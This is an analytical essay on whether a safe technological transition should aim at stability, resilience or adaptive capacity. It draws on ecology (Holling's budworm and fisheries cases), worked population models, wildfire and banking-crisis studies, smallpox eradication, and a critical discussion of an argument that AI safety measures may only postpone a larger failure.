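# Stability, Resilience or Adaptive Capacity as the Aim of a Safe Technological Transition

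## The question and its basic concepts

A technological transition is a period in which a new technology changes what people and institutions can do and leaves society arranged differently. The industrial revolution was one, and the spread of artificial intelligence is the present one. Anyone who wants such a change to go safely has to decide what to protect while it happens. One option is to preserve existing jobs, institutions and the balance of power. Another is to let some of these go but preserve the functions people depend on, such as a food supply, working hospitals or a way to remove a bad government. A third is to protect the ability to recover from damage and adjust, and to accept that institutions, and perhaps some functions, will change in ways nobody can fully predict.

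These aims rarely conflict in quiet times. A bank that resumes normal business the day after a computer failure has kept its present state, its function and its ability to recover. A transition brings the aims into conflict. The usual test of whether a system coped with a shock is whether it returned to normal, but a transition changes what is normal. If success means returning to the starting point, every transition is a failure, including those that people are later glad of. But people can't tell a successful change from a collapse if any new arrangement counts as success. They also have to choose an aim before they know where the change will end.

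Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from ecology, where researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether a steady system is a safe one.

### Stable states and basins

A disturbance is an event or pressure that pushes a system away from how it was working. A stable state is a condition to which the system returns after a small disturbance. Many systems have more than one stable state. A lake, for example, can stay clear or stay murky and full of algae, and in either condition small changes tend to cancel out. The basin of attraction of a stable state is the set of all conditions from which the system will return to that state. The edge of the basin is a threshold, and a clear lake pushed past it drifts towards algae instead of back to clear water.

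Ecologists often draw this as a ball on a landscape where the valleys are basins, the valley bottoms are stable states and the ridges are thresholds. Meyer (2015), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology*, warns against taking the picture too literally, because a real ball has momentum, whereas speed in these models depends only on the slope at each moment. The picture still helps distinguish two measurements. Return time is how long the system takes to recover from a small push, conventionally measured as the time in which the displacement shrinks to 1/e, about 37 per cent, of its original size. The distance to the threshold, or margin, is the size of the push that would carry the ball over the ridge.

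A system can leave its basin when a shock pushes it across the boundary, or when the boundary itself moves past the system. Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, describe the second, slower process in lakes. As phosphorus from fertiliser and manure builds up in the surrounding soils, the clear-water basin shrinks and the murky-water basin widens, though the lake may look the same for a long time. A new technology often acts more like this build-up than like a sudden shock. It changes which arrangements can last, so an institution may end up outside its old basin even though the institution hasn't changed.

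Meyer sorts such shifts into three types by how hard they are to reverse. After a reversible shift, undoing the cause brings the old state back. After a hysteretic shift, people have to go well beyond the original conditions before the system returns. After an irreversible shift, no possible reduction in the cause is enough. Some lakes, for example, would clear only if the phosphorus flowing into them fell below zero, which is impossible. Meyer adds that the label depends on the tools available, since dredging the sediment may clear a lake that no cut in the inflow could.

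Two more terms, robustness and adaptive capacity, describe ways of preparing. Robustness is the ability to withstand a known set of disturbances. A sea wall three metres high is robust to surges of up to three metres, but its height would make little difference to the town in an earthquake. Adaptive capacity is the ability to change how a system works when conditions change, including in response to threats that nobody foresaw. A system has it only if the means to change, such as spare crews, savings and someone with the authority to drop the plan, are in place before anyone needs them.

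### Holling on stability and resilience

The distinction between stability and resilience used throughout this literature comes from the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling. Ecologists had been using "stability" to mean both steadiness near an equilibrium and the likelihood of survival. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) proposed separate terms for the two. He defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, with a more stable system returning faster and fluctuating less. He defined resilience as the ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships among the system's parts. A system can be highly resilient but not very stable, or the reverse.

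Holling's main case was the spruce budworm, an insect that strips the needles from fir and spruce in the forests of eastern Canada. It is usually very rare, because birds, parasites and other natural enemies keep its numbers low. In those years balsam fir increases relative to spruce and birch, until mature fir dominates the forest. If several unusually dry years then come in a row, the budworm multiplies faster than its enemies can respond. It kills the mature fir over huge areas and runs short of food, its population collapses, and its enemies regain control. Spruce and birch, which suffer less or not at all, survive alongside a dense crop of seedlings, and the sequence begins again. Foresters had counted six outbreaks since the early 1700s.

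This forest is very unstable, since its insect numbers swing enormously, but the swings keep it going. Without outbreaks, fir would crowd out the spruce and birch, and without the regrowth that follows an outbreak, later generations of budworm would have nothing to eat. Holling concluded that the forest was resilient because it was unstable. A thirty-year survey of Canada's major forest insects found a similar pattern. Populations in harsh, variable climates fluctuated widely but could absorb extremes, while those in mild regions had steadier numbers and coped less well with a year of unusual weather.

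In the Great Lakes fisheries, by contrast, steady catches hid a loss of resilience. Lake Michigan's lake trout catch fluctuated around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940. It then rose for four years and collapsed, and by the 1950s the trout had almost gone. The trigger was probably the sea lamprey, a predator that had spread through the lakes after the Welland Canal opened, but lampreys were still scarce when the trout collapsed. Holling argued that decades of heavy fishing had already made the trout less resilient while catches looked healthy, and that some other shock would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not come. He inferred that managers who achieve a constant maximum yield may make extinction more likely by doing so. Managers who aim at resilience would instead keep options open, value variety, and assume that future events will surprise them.

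Holling admitted that the sample of cases was biased, that few had long records, and that some badly disturbed systems had recovered completely. In a later commentary, *Resilience Redounding*, Savage finds few true conclusions in Holling's paper and reads it as a call to arms. Biologists have also disputed its account of the spruce budworm, and *Avian Predation in a Declining Outbreak Population of the Spruce Budworm*, a study of birds that feed on the insect, recounts the disagreement. Holling shared the view that predators hold the budworm at a separate low equilibrium from which it occasionally escapes. The ecologist Royama rejected this because the field data gave no sign that the insect behaves differently at low and high numbers. In Royama's account, the population cycles because larval deaths depend on population density and lag behind it.

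If Royama is right, the budworm is a poor example of a system with two basins. But the distinction between stability and resilience survives, because a population that swings through a huge cycle for centuries is still both unstable and persistent. Holling had noted that one could describe the forest as a single large cycle, but he thought the two-basin description was more accurate.

### Engineering and ecological resilience

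In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, Holling (1996) restated his 1973 contrast between stability and resilience in the terms that most writers now use. Engineering resilience, which he had earlier called stability, is how fast a system returns to its stable state after a disturbance. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance the system can absorb before it moves to a different kind of state. Holling linked engineering resilience with "fail-safe" design, which tries to prevent failure, and ecological resilience with "safe-fail" design, which tries to make failure survivable.

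The change of labels has caused confusion ever since. *Modeling social resilience* (2023), for example, presents Holling's definition of stability, word for word, as his notion of resilience. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) records another meaning, in which a system is resilient if outsiders need little effort to bring it back after it has tipped into another state. Two people can therefore agree that a society should be resilient but want different things.

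The two definitions rest on different assumptions about how many stable states a system has. If there is only one, the system will always return to it, and only the speed of return is left to measure. Allen, Garmestiani and colleagues (2016), in *Ecological resilience*, regard that assumption as wrong for systems that combine people and nature. Holling saw the same problem in technology. He cited the economist Brian Arthur's work on increasing returns, in which a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it, so any of several competitors can win and then stay in place. An economy can therefore have several possible stable states.

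Holling's 1996 essay also describes what happened when people tried to hold the budworm forest steady. From the early 1950s New Brunswick sprayed insecticide from aircraft. The spraying delayed the death of trees and protected the pulp and paper industry, which built more mills in response. But it also left a moderate, persistent infestation over larger and larger areas, and mature stands slowly deteriorated. Costs climbed with the price of oil and with public pressure over the pesticides. In the early 1970s Holling had feared an outbreak worse than any before, but the main crisis was a shortage of wood. A forest inventory in the late 1970s showed that there would not be enough for the existing mills, as computer models had predicted, and the province passed a law that reorganised licensing and forest management. By Holling's account the new regime was hesitant but better. In other words,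 the forest had lost resilience, but its managers had enough adaptive capacity to change course.

From cases like this, Holling concluded that reducing variability inevitably reduces resilience in whatever part of the system people regulate. He found the same pattern in birds and mammals, which have thrived while holding their body temperature within a narrow band. Cold-blooded land animals can survive a range of internal temperatures of about 40 degrees Celsius, cold-blooded aquatic animals about 30, and warm-blooded animals only about 20. But temperature control lets warm-blooded animals stay active in heat and cold that would stop a lizard. Holling also stressed that this control comes from five overlapping mechanisms, none of them very efficient, rather than from one rigid rule. Three groups of animals are weak evidence for the word "inevitably", but the example does show that keeping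 one part of a system steady can let the whole function in a wider range of conditions.

Recent events in New Brunswick complicate the lesson further. According to WSHU (2025), an American public radio station, the province has used pesticides against a new budworm threat for about a decade and has kept numbers below outbreak level, even though insects keep arriving from a massive outbreak in neighbouring Quebec. The new programme treats small hotspots while numbers are still low, which in Holling's terms keeps the insect inside the low basin. The spraying of the 1950s and 1960s kept trees alive after the insect had already left that basin. Sustained control may therefore work when it acts early and on the right variable. However, a decade is a short test for an insect whose outbreaks come 30 to 40 years apart, and the earlier spraying also looked successful for its first ten years.

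### A worked example

A single equation shows how far the two kinds of resilience can diverge:

dx/dt = r x (1 − x/K)(x/A − 1)

Here x is the size of a population, r sets how fast it grows, K is the size its environment can support, and A is a threshold below which the population dies out, for instance because individuals can no longer find mates. Between A and K both brackets are positive, so the population grows towards K. Above K the first bracket is negative, and the population shrinks back to K. Below A the second bracket is negative, and the population shrinks to zero. The equation therefore has two stable states, K and zero.

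The margin at K is K − A. The slope of the right-hand side at x = K is −r(K/A − 1), so a small displacement from K decays at the rate r(K/A − 1), and the return time is 1 divided by that rate. With K = 100, we can compare a fast system (r = 1, A = 50) with a wide one (r = 0.05, A = 10).

| | Fast system | Wide system |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate r | 1 | 0.05 |
| Threshold A | 50 | 10 |
| Return time | 1 | about 2.2 |
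| Margin | 50 | 90 |
| Sudden loss of 10 | back to 99 in about 2.6 time units | back to 99 in about 5.6 |
| Sudden loss of 60 | dies out | back to 99 in about 15 |
| Largest steady drain it survives | about 9.6 per time unit | about 6.3 per time unit |

After a small loss, the fast system recovers in less than half the time the wide system takes, so anyone who had seen only small losses would call it the more resilient of the two. A loss of 60 leaves each population at 40. That is below the fast system's threshold of 50, so its population declines to zero despite its quick growth. The wide system is still far above its threshold of 10 and slowly recovers.

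A system with a wide margin can fare worse than one that recovers quickly. Suppose that instead of one blow there is a constant loss, such as fishing, of 8 units per unit of time. The fast system settles at about 88 and persists. The wide system dies out because it cannot grow quickly enough at any population size to replace what it loses. Meyer makes the general point that when disturbances repeat, the outcome depends on how far the system recovers between them, so recovery speed matters for ecological resilience too.

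Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo (2021), in *Resilience of dynamical systems*, used the same equation, with K set to 1, to rank five imaginary species on seven measures. The species with the widest margin recovered most slowly from a small push, and the one with the narrowest margin recovered fastest. Four of the five were the most resilient on at least one measure. They advise naming the threat before choosing the measure. Distance to the threshold suits a single catastrophe, the rate of return suits small shocks, and the strongest pull back towards the stable state anywhere in the basin suits a continuous drain.

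Within one system the two properties often decline together. As A rises towards K, the margin shrinks and the return time lengthens. Researchers call this lengthening critical slowing down and have proposed it as an early warning of collapse. But the warning can fail. If the fast system's threshold rises from 50 to 80 while its growth rate rises from 1 to 4, the margin drops from 50 to 20 but the return time stays at exactly 1, so an observer who tracked only the speed of recovery would miss the change.

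### Changing the system on purpose

The equation leaves out the ability of people in any society to notice that A is rising and do something about it. Walker and colleagues added this ability in 2004, in a paper on social-ecological systems, meaning people together with the environment they live from. They define adaptability as the capacity of the people in a system to influence its resilience. People can move a threshold further away, make the system harder to push towards it, or steer the system back from it. They can also manage pressures from larger or smaller scales, as when a change in farming across a region determines what happens to a single lake. Adaptability in this sense is the part of adaptive capacity that people use to keep a system within a basin they want or to bring it back there.

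Walker and colleagues define transformability as the capacity to create a fundamentally new system when ecological, economic or social conditions make the existing one untenable. Their example is southeastern Zimbabwe, where decades of cattle ranching had degraded the land and the terms of trade had worsened. After a severe drought in the early 1980s, the owners of many separate ranches removed their cattle and fences and combined the land into a few wildlife conservancies, which they ran together for tourism and hunting. The region acquired a new stable state rather than returning to the old one, and wildlife and visitors replaced the number of cattle as what mattered. Walker and colleagues also list the industrial revolution as a transformation of the same kind on a far larger scale.

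From this point of view, resilience is not always good. A society can be stuck in a poor arrangement that resists every attempt to leave it, and then the task is to weaken that resilience. Walker and colleagues also expect a tension between keeping a desirable system resilient to shocks and building the capacity to replace it if necessary, since both compete for the same attention and resources. They think adaptability and transformability probably draw on some of the same things, such as plentiful and varied natural resources and infrastructure. They speculate that transformation also requires novelty, a wide range of education, expertise and occupations, and trust and variety in institutions. According to a later paper in *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, transformation at small scales can support resilience at larger ones, which partly eases the tension between the two. For example,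 firms and trades may disappear while the wider economy continues to feed people.

That answer works only after someone has decided which system should last. Walker and colleagues concede that the line between a closely related system and a fundamentally altered one can be fuzzy. A town that loses its mine and becomes a university town has adapted if the system is the town, but has transformed if the system is the mining economy. Anyone who says what a transition should preserve has to draw that line, and the mathematics of basins does not determine where it goes.

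Three design traditions differ in what they try to build. Engineers who aim for static stability want systems that keep working, or return to balance, with no active response. Resilience engineers want people and organisations that can extend what they are able to do when a surprise exceeds the plan, an ability they call graceful extensibility. Adaptive governance relies on many bodies that monitor results and revise the rules as they learn.

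## The argument that a system unable to re-stabilise is fragile

Resilience engineers and supporters of adaptive governance both distrust steadiness that depends on keeping trouble out, because they think it hides fragility. A system is fragile if a disturbance that could plausibly occur would make it lose an essential function for good. In numbered steps, the argument runs:

1. A technological transition brings disturbances that nobody can entirely foresee or block.
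2. A system that stays steady only because someone blocks disturbances has no way back once one gets through.
3. Suppressing small disturbances weakens the ability to recover and stores up larger failures.

Therefore a safe transition should aim at the capacity to settle again after a disturbance.

The first two premises are enough to establish fragility, since some disturbance will get through and the system will not recover from it. The third rules out the obvious response of relying on blocking as many disturbances as possible. The premises come from different fields, and some have much better evidence than others.

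### Whether anyone can foresee the disturbances

In *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1988) compared anticipation, which means preventing harm before it happens, with resilience, by which he meant learning from error how to bounce back in better shape. He thought resilience was usually the better strategy for dealing with risk. His main reason was that many serious risks, perhaps most, come as surprises, according to *Risks in the Modern World*, a summary of his views by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that favours deregulation. A defence against a predicted danger is wasted if a different one arrives, whereas people can use money, knowledge and skill against almost any problem. Wildavsky also argued that a generation that spends heavily on preventing possible harms leaves the next one with fewer resources for the harms it actually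 meets.

Wildavsky took part of this case from Holling. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on Wildavsky's work, quotes the lesson he drew from Holling's insect populations, that "low stability seems to introduce high resilience". Wildavsky's book is therefore not fully independent support for the ecological version of the argument.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, reached a similar view about systems in which one failure can set off others. In conventional risk assessment, planners consider threats one at a time and strengthen whatever each would damage. According to the OECD's *Resilience Strategies and Approaches to Contain Systemic Threats*, this works well when all the threats are known and understood, but nobody can prevent every kind of risk at once. Planners should therefore also prepare for recovery without specifying what they will be recovering from.

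One reply is that some dangers are foreseeable, and Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes prevent large harms. An invented example shows when prevention or recovery costs less. Suppose one of 100 possible disasters will strike a country and cost it 200 units. Preventing any one of them costs 1 unit. A recovery fund costs 20 units and cuts the loss to 50, whichever disaster strikes.

If nobody can tell which disaster is coming, the fund is best, with a total cost of 70. Blocking all 100 disasters would cost 100, and spending the same 20 units on blocking 20 at random would have an expected total cost of 180. But if forecasters can narrow the candidates to ten, the country can block all ten for 10 units and suffer no loss. And if the fund could not reduce the loss at all, as with extinction, blocking all 100 would be best, even though 99 of the defences would be unnecessary.

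Premise 1 is therefore true but modest. Because people cannot foresee everything, they need some ability to recover. Wildavsky's stronger preference for resilience also requires that forecasters predict poorly and that people can recover from most harms, and both conditions vary from one danger to another.

### Two meanings of settling again

"Re-stabilise" can mean returning to the old state or settling in any state that people find acceptable. The argument uses one meaning in its second premise and the other in its conclusion.

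If "re-stabilise" means returning to the old state, premise 2 is true almost by definition. When a system stays in that state only because disturbances are blocked, nothing returns it there after one gets through. But the conclusion would then be that people should prepare to go back to where they started, which a technological transition often makes impossible or pointless. For example, a town whose typists lost their jobs to word processors would not be any safer if it could bring back the typing pool.

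If "re-stabilise" means settling into any acceptable state, the conclusion suits a transition much better. But premise 2 is then no longer obviously true, because a system that cannot return to its old state may still reach a new one that is acceptable. The ranchers of southeastern Zimbabwe, for example, could not restore their degraded cattle land, but they settled into running wildlife conservancies.

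The same shift occurs in policy writing. The OECD chapter defines resilience as the capability to recover, and sets a return to full function as the goal for damaged infrastructure. It also treats adapting to new conditions as part of resilience. The chapter could therefore be cited in support of both repairing a power station and attracting new employers to a region that is losing its main industry, although these are different kinds of response.

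One way to repair the premise is to restate it in terms of functions. If a system provides something essential only while someone blocks disturbances, it has no other way to provide it once a disturbance gets through. This version is plausible but applies to fewer systems. It doesn't cover a hospital that has surge protectors to keep out electrical faults and generators for when the power fails anyway. The conclusion also needs to keep the word "acceptable", because a system can settle into an unacceptable state. In the population equation with two stable states, one of them was zero, which means the population had died out.

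### Evidence that suppression makes later failures worse

Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and several mechanisms could make it true. Suppressing trouble may let its cause build up. Suppression may also stop only the mild events, so that the severe ones still happen. It may remove the variety that recovery depends on, or encourage people to take bigger risks.

Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, gave the best-known ecological version of the premise. Their "pathology" is the loss of resilience that follows when managers reduce a system's natural range of variation. In their account, success makes this worse because an agency that has brought a forest or fishery under control drops research and monitoring in favour of efficiency, while industry invests as if the control will last and society demands more control. Their remedy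 is for managers to keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation.

Holling's 1996 essay gives an example from the dry grasslands of eastern and southern Africa, where wild herds used to graze intensely and then move on. Productive grasses spread between these bouts, but grazing animals preferred them, so each bout gave an advantage to tougher, deep-rooted grasses that could survive drought. Ranchers replaced the bouts with moderate, constant grazing by cattle. The productive grasses then always had the advantage, and the deep-rooted ones declined. Steady grazing had removed the variety the grassland needed to recover, so a drought that the old mixture would have survived could let woody shrubs take over.

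On the west coast of North America, hatcheries made salmon catches larger and more predictable. Commercial and sport fishers responded by investing and fishing more, which wiped out many of the less productive wild stocks. The industry came to depend on a few hatchery-supported stocks, whose productivity then began to fall as conditions in the ocean changed.

Researchers who were developing the theory chose these case histories, and nobody counted the managed forests and fisheries that stayed healthy. Holling came to see the decline as temporary in the two cases he had followed longest, the salmon and the budworm, because crises eventually forced people to learn and reorganise. If he was right, suppression made those systems worse but did not make them fragile in the full sense, which requires a permanent loss.

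Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, tried to make the theory testable by combining Holling and Meffe's account with two others. In the combined account, managers simplify a system to one or two outputs and then control it to raise those outputs. This control suppresses whatever their simplified view leaves out, and the system loses resilience. Cox points out that this sequence can fail to occur, because managing for one goal sometimes protects everything the goal depends on. Much of the United States' Endangered Species Act rests on the hope that protecting one species will also protect its habitat.

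Cox also warns against assuming that less control is better. With no control, users may exhaust a shared resource, and local communities and private firms can get stuck treating symptoms just as governments do. Cox concludes that the useful question is how much and what kind of control to apply.

#### Wildfire

Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, simulated wildfires because fire crews work almost everywhere, leaving no real landscapes for comparison. They ran each fire under five policies, starting from the same weather and fuel conditions. One policy was no suppression, and three were increasingly strong versions of normal firefighting, which puts out mild fires easily and extreme fires hardly at all. The fifth, called progressive suppression, let mild fires burn and concentrated on more intense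 ones. They simulated 5 million fires across a range of dryness and another 5 million across a range of fuel.

Under the strongest normal suppression policy, the average share of a fire's area that burned at high severity was more than double the share without suppression. Average severity rose by the same amount as 102 years of drying from climate change would have caused. The largest 1 per cent of fires accounted for 91 per cent of the area burned, compared with 4 per cent without suppression. The pattern is similar for real fires in the United States, where 1 per cent of fires account for 98 per cent of the area burned.

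However, the simulation does not show danger building up. Each simulated fire is unaffected by earlier ones, so no extra fuel accumulates when crews put a fire out. Kreider and colleagues treat that accumulation as a separate, well-known effect, and they think leaving it out made their estimates conservative. They isolated the effect of crews removing mild fires while extreme ones remain. This can make the typical fire worse without increasing the total damage, and suppression did reduce the total area burned. If the severe share doubles while the total area falls by more than half, fewer hectares burn severely.

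Another simulation study, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, modelled Mediterranean landscapes. Strong active firefighting cut the burned area by up to about 89 per cent, with little difference between climates, and large fires made up a smaller share of what still burned. The effect of suppression probably depends on how well crews can fight the biggest fires. Kreider and colleagues assume that crews can do almost nothing against the most intense ones.

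The most useful result for premise 3 is that the progressive policy reduced the share burned at high severity by about 15 to 17 per cent compared with no suppression. So suppressing disturbances did not always make the remaining ones worse, and the outcome depended on which disturbances the crews suppressed.

#### Banking crises

In finance, the build-up happens in people's behaviour. The economist Hyman Minsky argued that calm leads to crises because investors and lenders take more risk when they see little of it. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested this with share prices from 60 countries, some going back to 1800, and a record of 259 banking crises. They measured volatility, meaning how widely a country's monthly share returns varied over a year, and compared it with that country's trend, using only information available at the time. They then asked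 whether unusually high or low volatility over the previous few years made a crisis more likely, after allowing for income, inflation, public debt and the quality of political institutions.

The level of volatility did not predict crises, but long periods of unusually low volatility did. A 1 per cent fall in volatility below its trend, averaged over the previous five years, went with a 1.01 per cent rise in the probability of a crisis. The rise was 0.64 per cent over one year and 0.84 per cent over ten. A suggested explanation is that people need a few years of calm before they change their expectations, but that after a decade the calm seems normal and no longer encourages extra risk.

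Smaller modern samples support Minsky's explanation. After long calm periods, lending grew too fast, and banks and other financial firms held more assets for each unit of their own capital. Risk rules can contribute to this. Suppose a bank allows itself to lose no more than 10 million in a typical bad month. If share prices fall by 20 per cent in such a month, it can hold 50 million of shares. If markets become calmer and the typical bad month brings a fall of only 10 per cent, the same rule allows it to hold 100 million. When falls of 20 per cent return, the bank could lose 20 million.

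However, Danielsson and colleagues measured how calm markets were, not whether authorities had suppressed disturbances. Markets may be calm because a central bank intervened or because a few years were uneventful, and the analysis doesn't distinguish between the two. It is good evidence that calm encourages risk-taking, but only indirect evidence that authorities who create calm cause crises. Danielsson and colleagues also found that countries were less likely to have a banking crisis if they had suffered one in the previous five years, perhaps because people had become more cautious. This fits the idea that people learn from failures, though banking crises are costly.

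### Smallpox as a counterexample

Anyone who applied premise 3 without exceptions would have advised against eradicating smallpox. In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign, the disease was still killing about 2 million people a year. Health workers vaccinated whole populations, then increasingly traced outbreaks and vaccinated the people around them. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Countries stopped routine vaccination, and most people now alive have never been vaccinated against smallpox.

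Immunity lapsed, as premise 3 implies it would. If the smallpox virus escaped from a laboratory today, it would spread among people with much less protection than their grandparents had. Mpox, a related disease, can also spread more easily now because the smallpox vaccine protects against it too and fewer people have had it.

Eradicating smallpox made the world more fragile to one unlikely event, the return of the disease, but clearly much safer overall. Smallpox had been killing 2 million people a year, so a return that killed 100 million would have to happen more than once every 50 years to cancel the gain.

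Smallpox differs from wildfire in the source of the disturbance. Lightning keeps striking and wood keeps growing however many fires crews put out. Smallpox had no animal host and passed only from person to person, so once health workers broke the last chain of infection, no natural source of the disease remained. The remaining dangers are the laboratory stocks in the United States and Russia and the possibility that someone will synthesise the virus. Governments also kept some capacity to recover by stockpiling vaccine, which can prevent the disease or make it milder even when given a few days after exposure.

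Premise 3 is therefore most convincing when the source of the disturbance persists or grows behind the barrier, or when people take greater risks because they trust the barrier. It is much weaker when someone can remove the source.

### Postponing failure while the danger grows

In *AI Safety* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne apply similar reasoning to a danger that grows with time. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, but she would still fall, and from a height that might kill her, so it would be kinder to refuse.

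Cappelen and colleagues give a four-premise argument against some AI safety measures. First, a serious AI failure is certain to happen, where "serious" means something like directly killing at least 10,000 people. Second, the more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result. Third, safety measures increase how powerful AI is expected to be at that point. Fourth, people should not do what they expect to make things worse. The conclusion is that people should not provide the safety measures. They present this as a puzzle for anyone who rejects the conclusion, who must say which premise is false. They exempt precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time.

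A simple model shows how much depends on the certainty of failure. Suppose AI's power grows at a rate g of 0.1 a year and a failure does damage in proportion to that power, starting from 1. Let h be the yearly rate of failure, which safety work reduces, and let T be the time at which the danger ends. The expected damage from the first failure is

D = ∫₀ᵀ h e^(−ht) e^(gt) dt

| Failure rate h | Chance of a failure within 20 years | Expected damage if the danger ends after 20 years | Expected damage if the danger never ends |
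|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | almost 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.20 | 98% | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| 0.10 | 86% | 2.00 | no limit |
| 0.05 | 63% | 1.72 | no limit |
| 0.02 | 33% | 0.99 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 18% | 0.56 | no limit |

If the danger never ends, failure is certain and better safety work only makes the failure larger, as Cappelen and colleagues argue. If the danger ends after 20 years, perhaps because researchers find a lasting solution, modest safety work still makes things worse on these numbers, but very good safety work makes them better.

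Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply, one of which comes from optimists. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people, rules and devices. Near-perfect safety also requires ever finer control, which doing damage does not. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, chance fluctuations would eventually put danger ahead.

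Others would accept that failure will come and try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply that damage control faces the same obstacles, that it cannot bring back the dead, and that it may itself delay failures until AI is more powerful. They concede that some measures might still be worthwhile. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would make the climber less likely to fall and let her slow herself if she did.

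Cappelen and colleagues call the third group holists, because they look beyond the first failure. Some holists think the benefits of AI will outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider this view too speculative to rely on. Other holists expect people to learn more from a bad first failure than from a mild one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that chalk is a mistake on every climb if it is a mistake on one, but they admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks that only a bad fall would end climbing permanently.

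One exchange concerns a terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town and then a city. Saving the village means that the first successful attack will be on the town and will kill far more people, yet saving the village is obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that AI may be different because an early disaster might lead to precautions that prevent a later one. The whole argument depends on this possibility. The climber's fall ends the climb, but developers can carry on after a small AI failure. Unless the failure stops them or changes what they do, it adds to the harm without preventing a later disaster.

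Making recovery the aim also carries a risk. A society that recovers smoothly from each AI failure has less reason to stop building more powerful systems, and it may continue until one does damage that it cannot repair.

### Fragility that builds up or moves elsewhere

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that might contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim suggests that individually harmless inventions could have a similar result. On this hypothesis, if technological development continues indefinitely, the systems people depend on become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

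If a system needs all of its N parts, and part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N). If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a system with ten parts has about a 10 per cent chance of failing, and one with a hundred parts has a 63 per cent chance. A family farm once needed little more than the family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers, which can fail for many farms at once.

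If each of the hundred parts has an independent spare, the chance of failure drops from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. Manheim replies that spares are often not independent. Car makers had tried to protect their supply chains, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they found that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. Similarly, two copies of a computer program contain the same bugs. Firms also spend less on back-ups than would be best for society, because the most a firm can lose is its own existence, even if its collapse harms many others.

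Manheim adds that moderate caution may be dangerous. Frequent failures would show how fragile a system had become. If firms invest just enough to make failures rare, the system has time to grow more complex and interconnected before the next one, and by then nobody may be able to return to a simpler version. This is premise 3 applied to technology in general.

The argument remains a hypothesis, and Manheim lists what would refute it. New technologies might make all critical systems both sturdier and more efficient, growth might make back-ups cheap, or engineers might get much better at finding weak points. Computer networks are already an exception because they were designed to tolerate faults, though only the kinds their designers expected. Manheim recommends investing in technologies that promote resilience, and he thinks that restricting some technological development and strengthening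 global governance would also reduce the risk.

Anderies and Levin (2023), in *Conservation of fragility and the collapse of social orders*, question whether anyone can remove fragility. They regard regulatory feedbacks, the processes by which organisms and societies correct themselves, as extraordinarily powerful, but argue that robustness has hard limits and that regulation creates fragility of one kind when it adds robustness of another. As feedbacks come to link natural resources and infrastructure with politics and markets, the network becomes hard to understand, and people can lose sight of where it is fragile.

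Warm-blooded animals illustrate the trade-off. Holling noted that they spend about ten times as much energy on metabolism as cold-blooded animals do, so keeping a steady temperature makes them much more dependent on finding food. The OECD chapter describes a similar trade-off in financial markets, which adapt to shocks but become more brittle as they grow more complex and investors become more willing to take risks.

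If fragility moves in this way, investing in recovery will move it too. A hospital with back-up generators depends less on the electricity grid and more on fuel deliveries. The investment can still be worthwhile, because fragility is much less harmful in some places than in others. The hospital loses power only if both the grid and the fuel supply fail, and most power cuts end before the fuel runs out. Planners who think this way would ask which disturbances are common, which losses are permanent, and where a weak point would do the least harm.

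### Why recovery may not be enough

Even if all three premises always held, they would show only that an inability to recover is a defect. The ability to re-stabilise may be necessary for a safe transition without being sufficient, just as a car needs working brakes but is still unsafe if its steering has failed.

A country could lose a tenth of its people in each of several disasters and return to its old output every time. It would have succeeded by the standard of recovery, but few people would call it safe. A dictatorship that regains control after every uprising also re-stabilises, though its opponents want it to fail. A faster or more reliable recovery would not prevent the deaths in the first case or end the dictatorship in the second.

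Being unable to re-stabilise is a defect, but the argument needs another premise to show that re-stabilising should be the aim. The premise is that a society able to settle again will thereby have protected whatever else matters in the transition. The studies of grasslands, fires and banks do not test this. Whether it holds depends partly on where a society settles and what it loses on the way, and partly on which of those losses people will accept.

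## Designs that keep working without a response

Some engineers try to avoid the losses that occur before a system fully recovers by designing for static stability, which means that the system's essential function continues after a failure even if nobody and nothing responds. A boat with a heavy keel rights itself without help from its crew, whereas some fighter aircraft stay under control only because computers constantly correct them. The idea is most developed in cloud computing and nuclear power, where a failure can develop faster than people can respond.

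### Amazon's version

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computing power, divides each of its regions into zones with separate power supplies, far enough apart that one tornado or earthquake should not damage two of them. According to AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones*, a statically stable service keeps working as before when something it depends on fails, though it may not receive new information during the failure.

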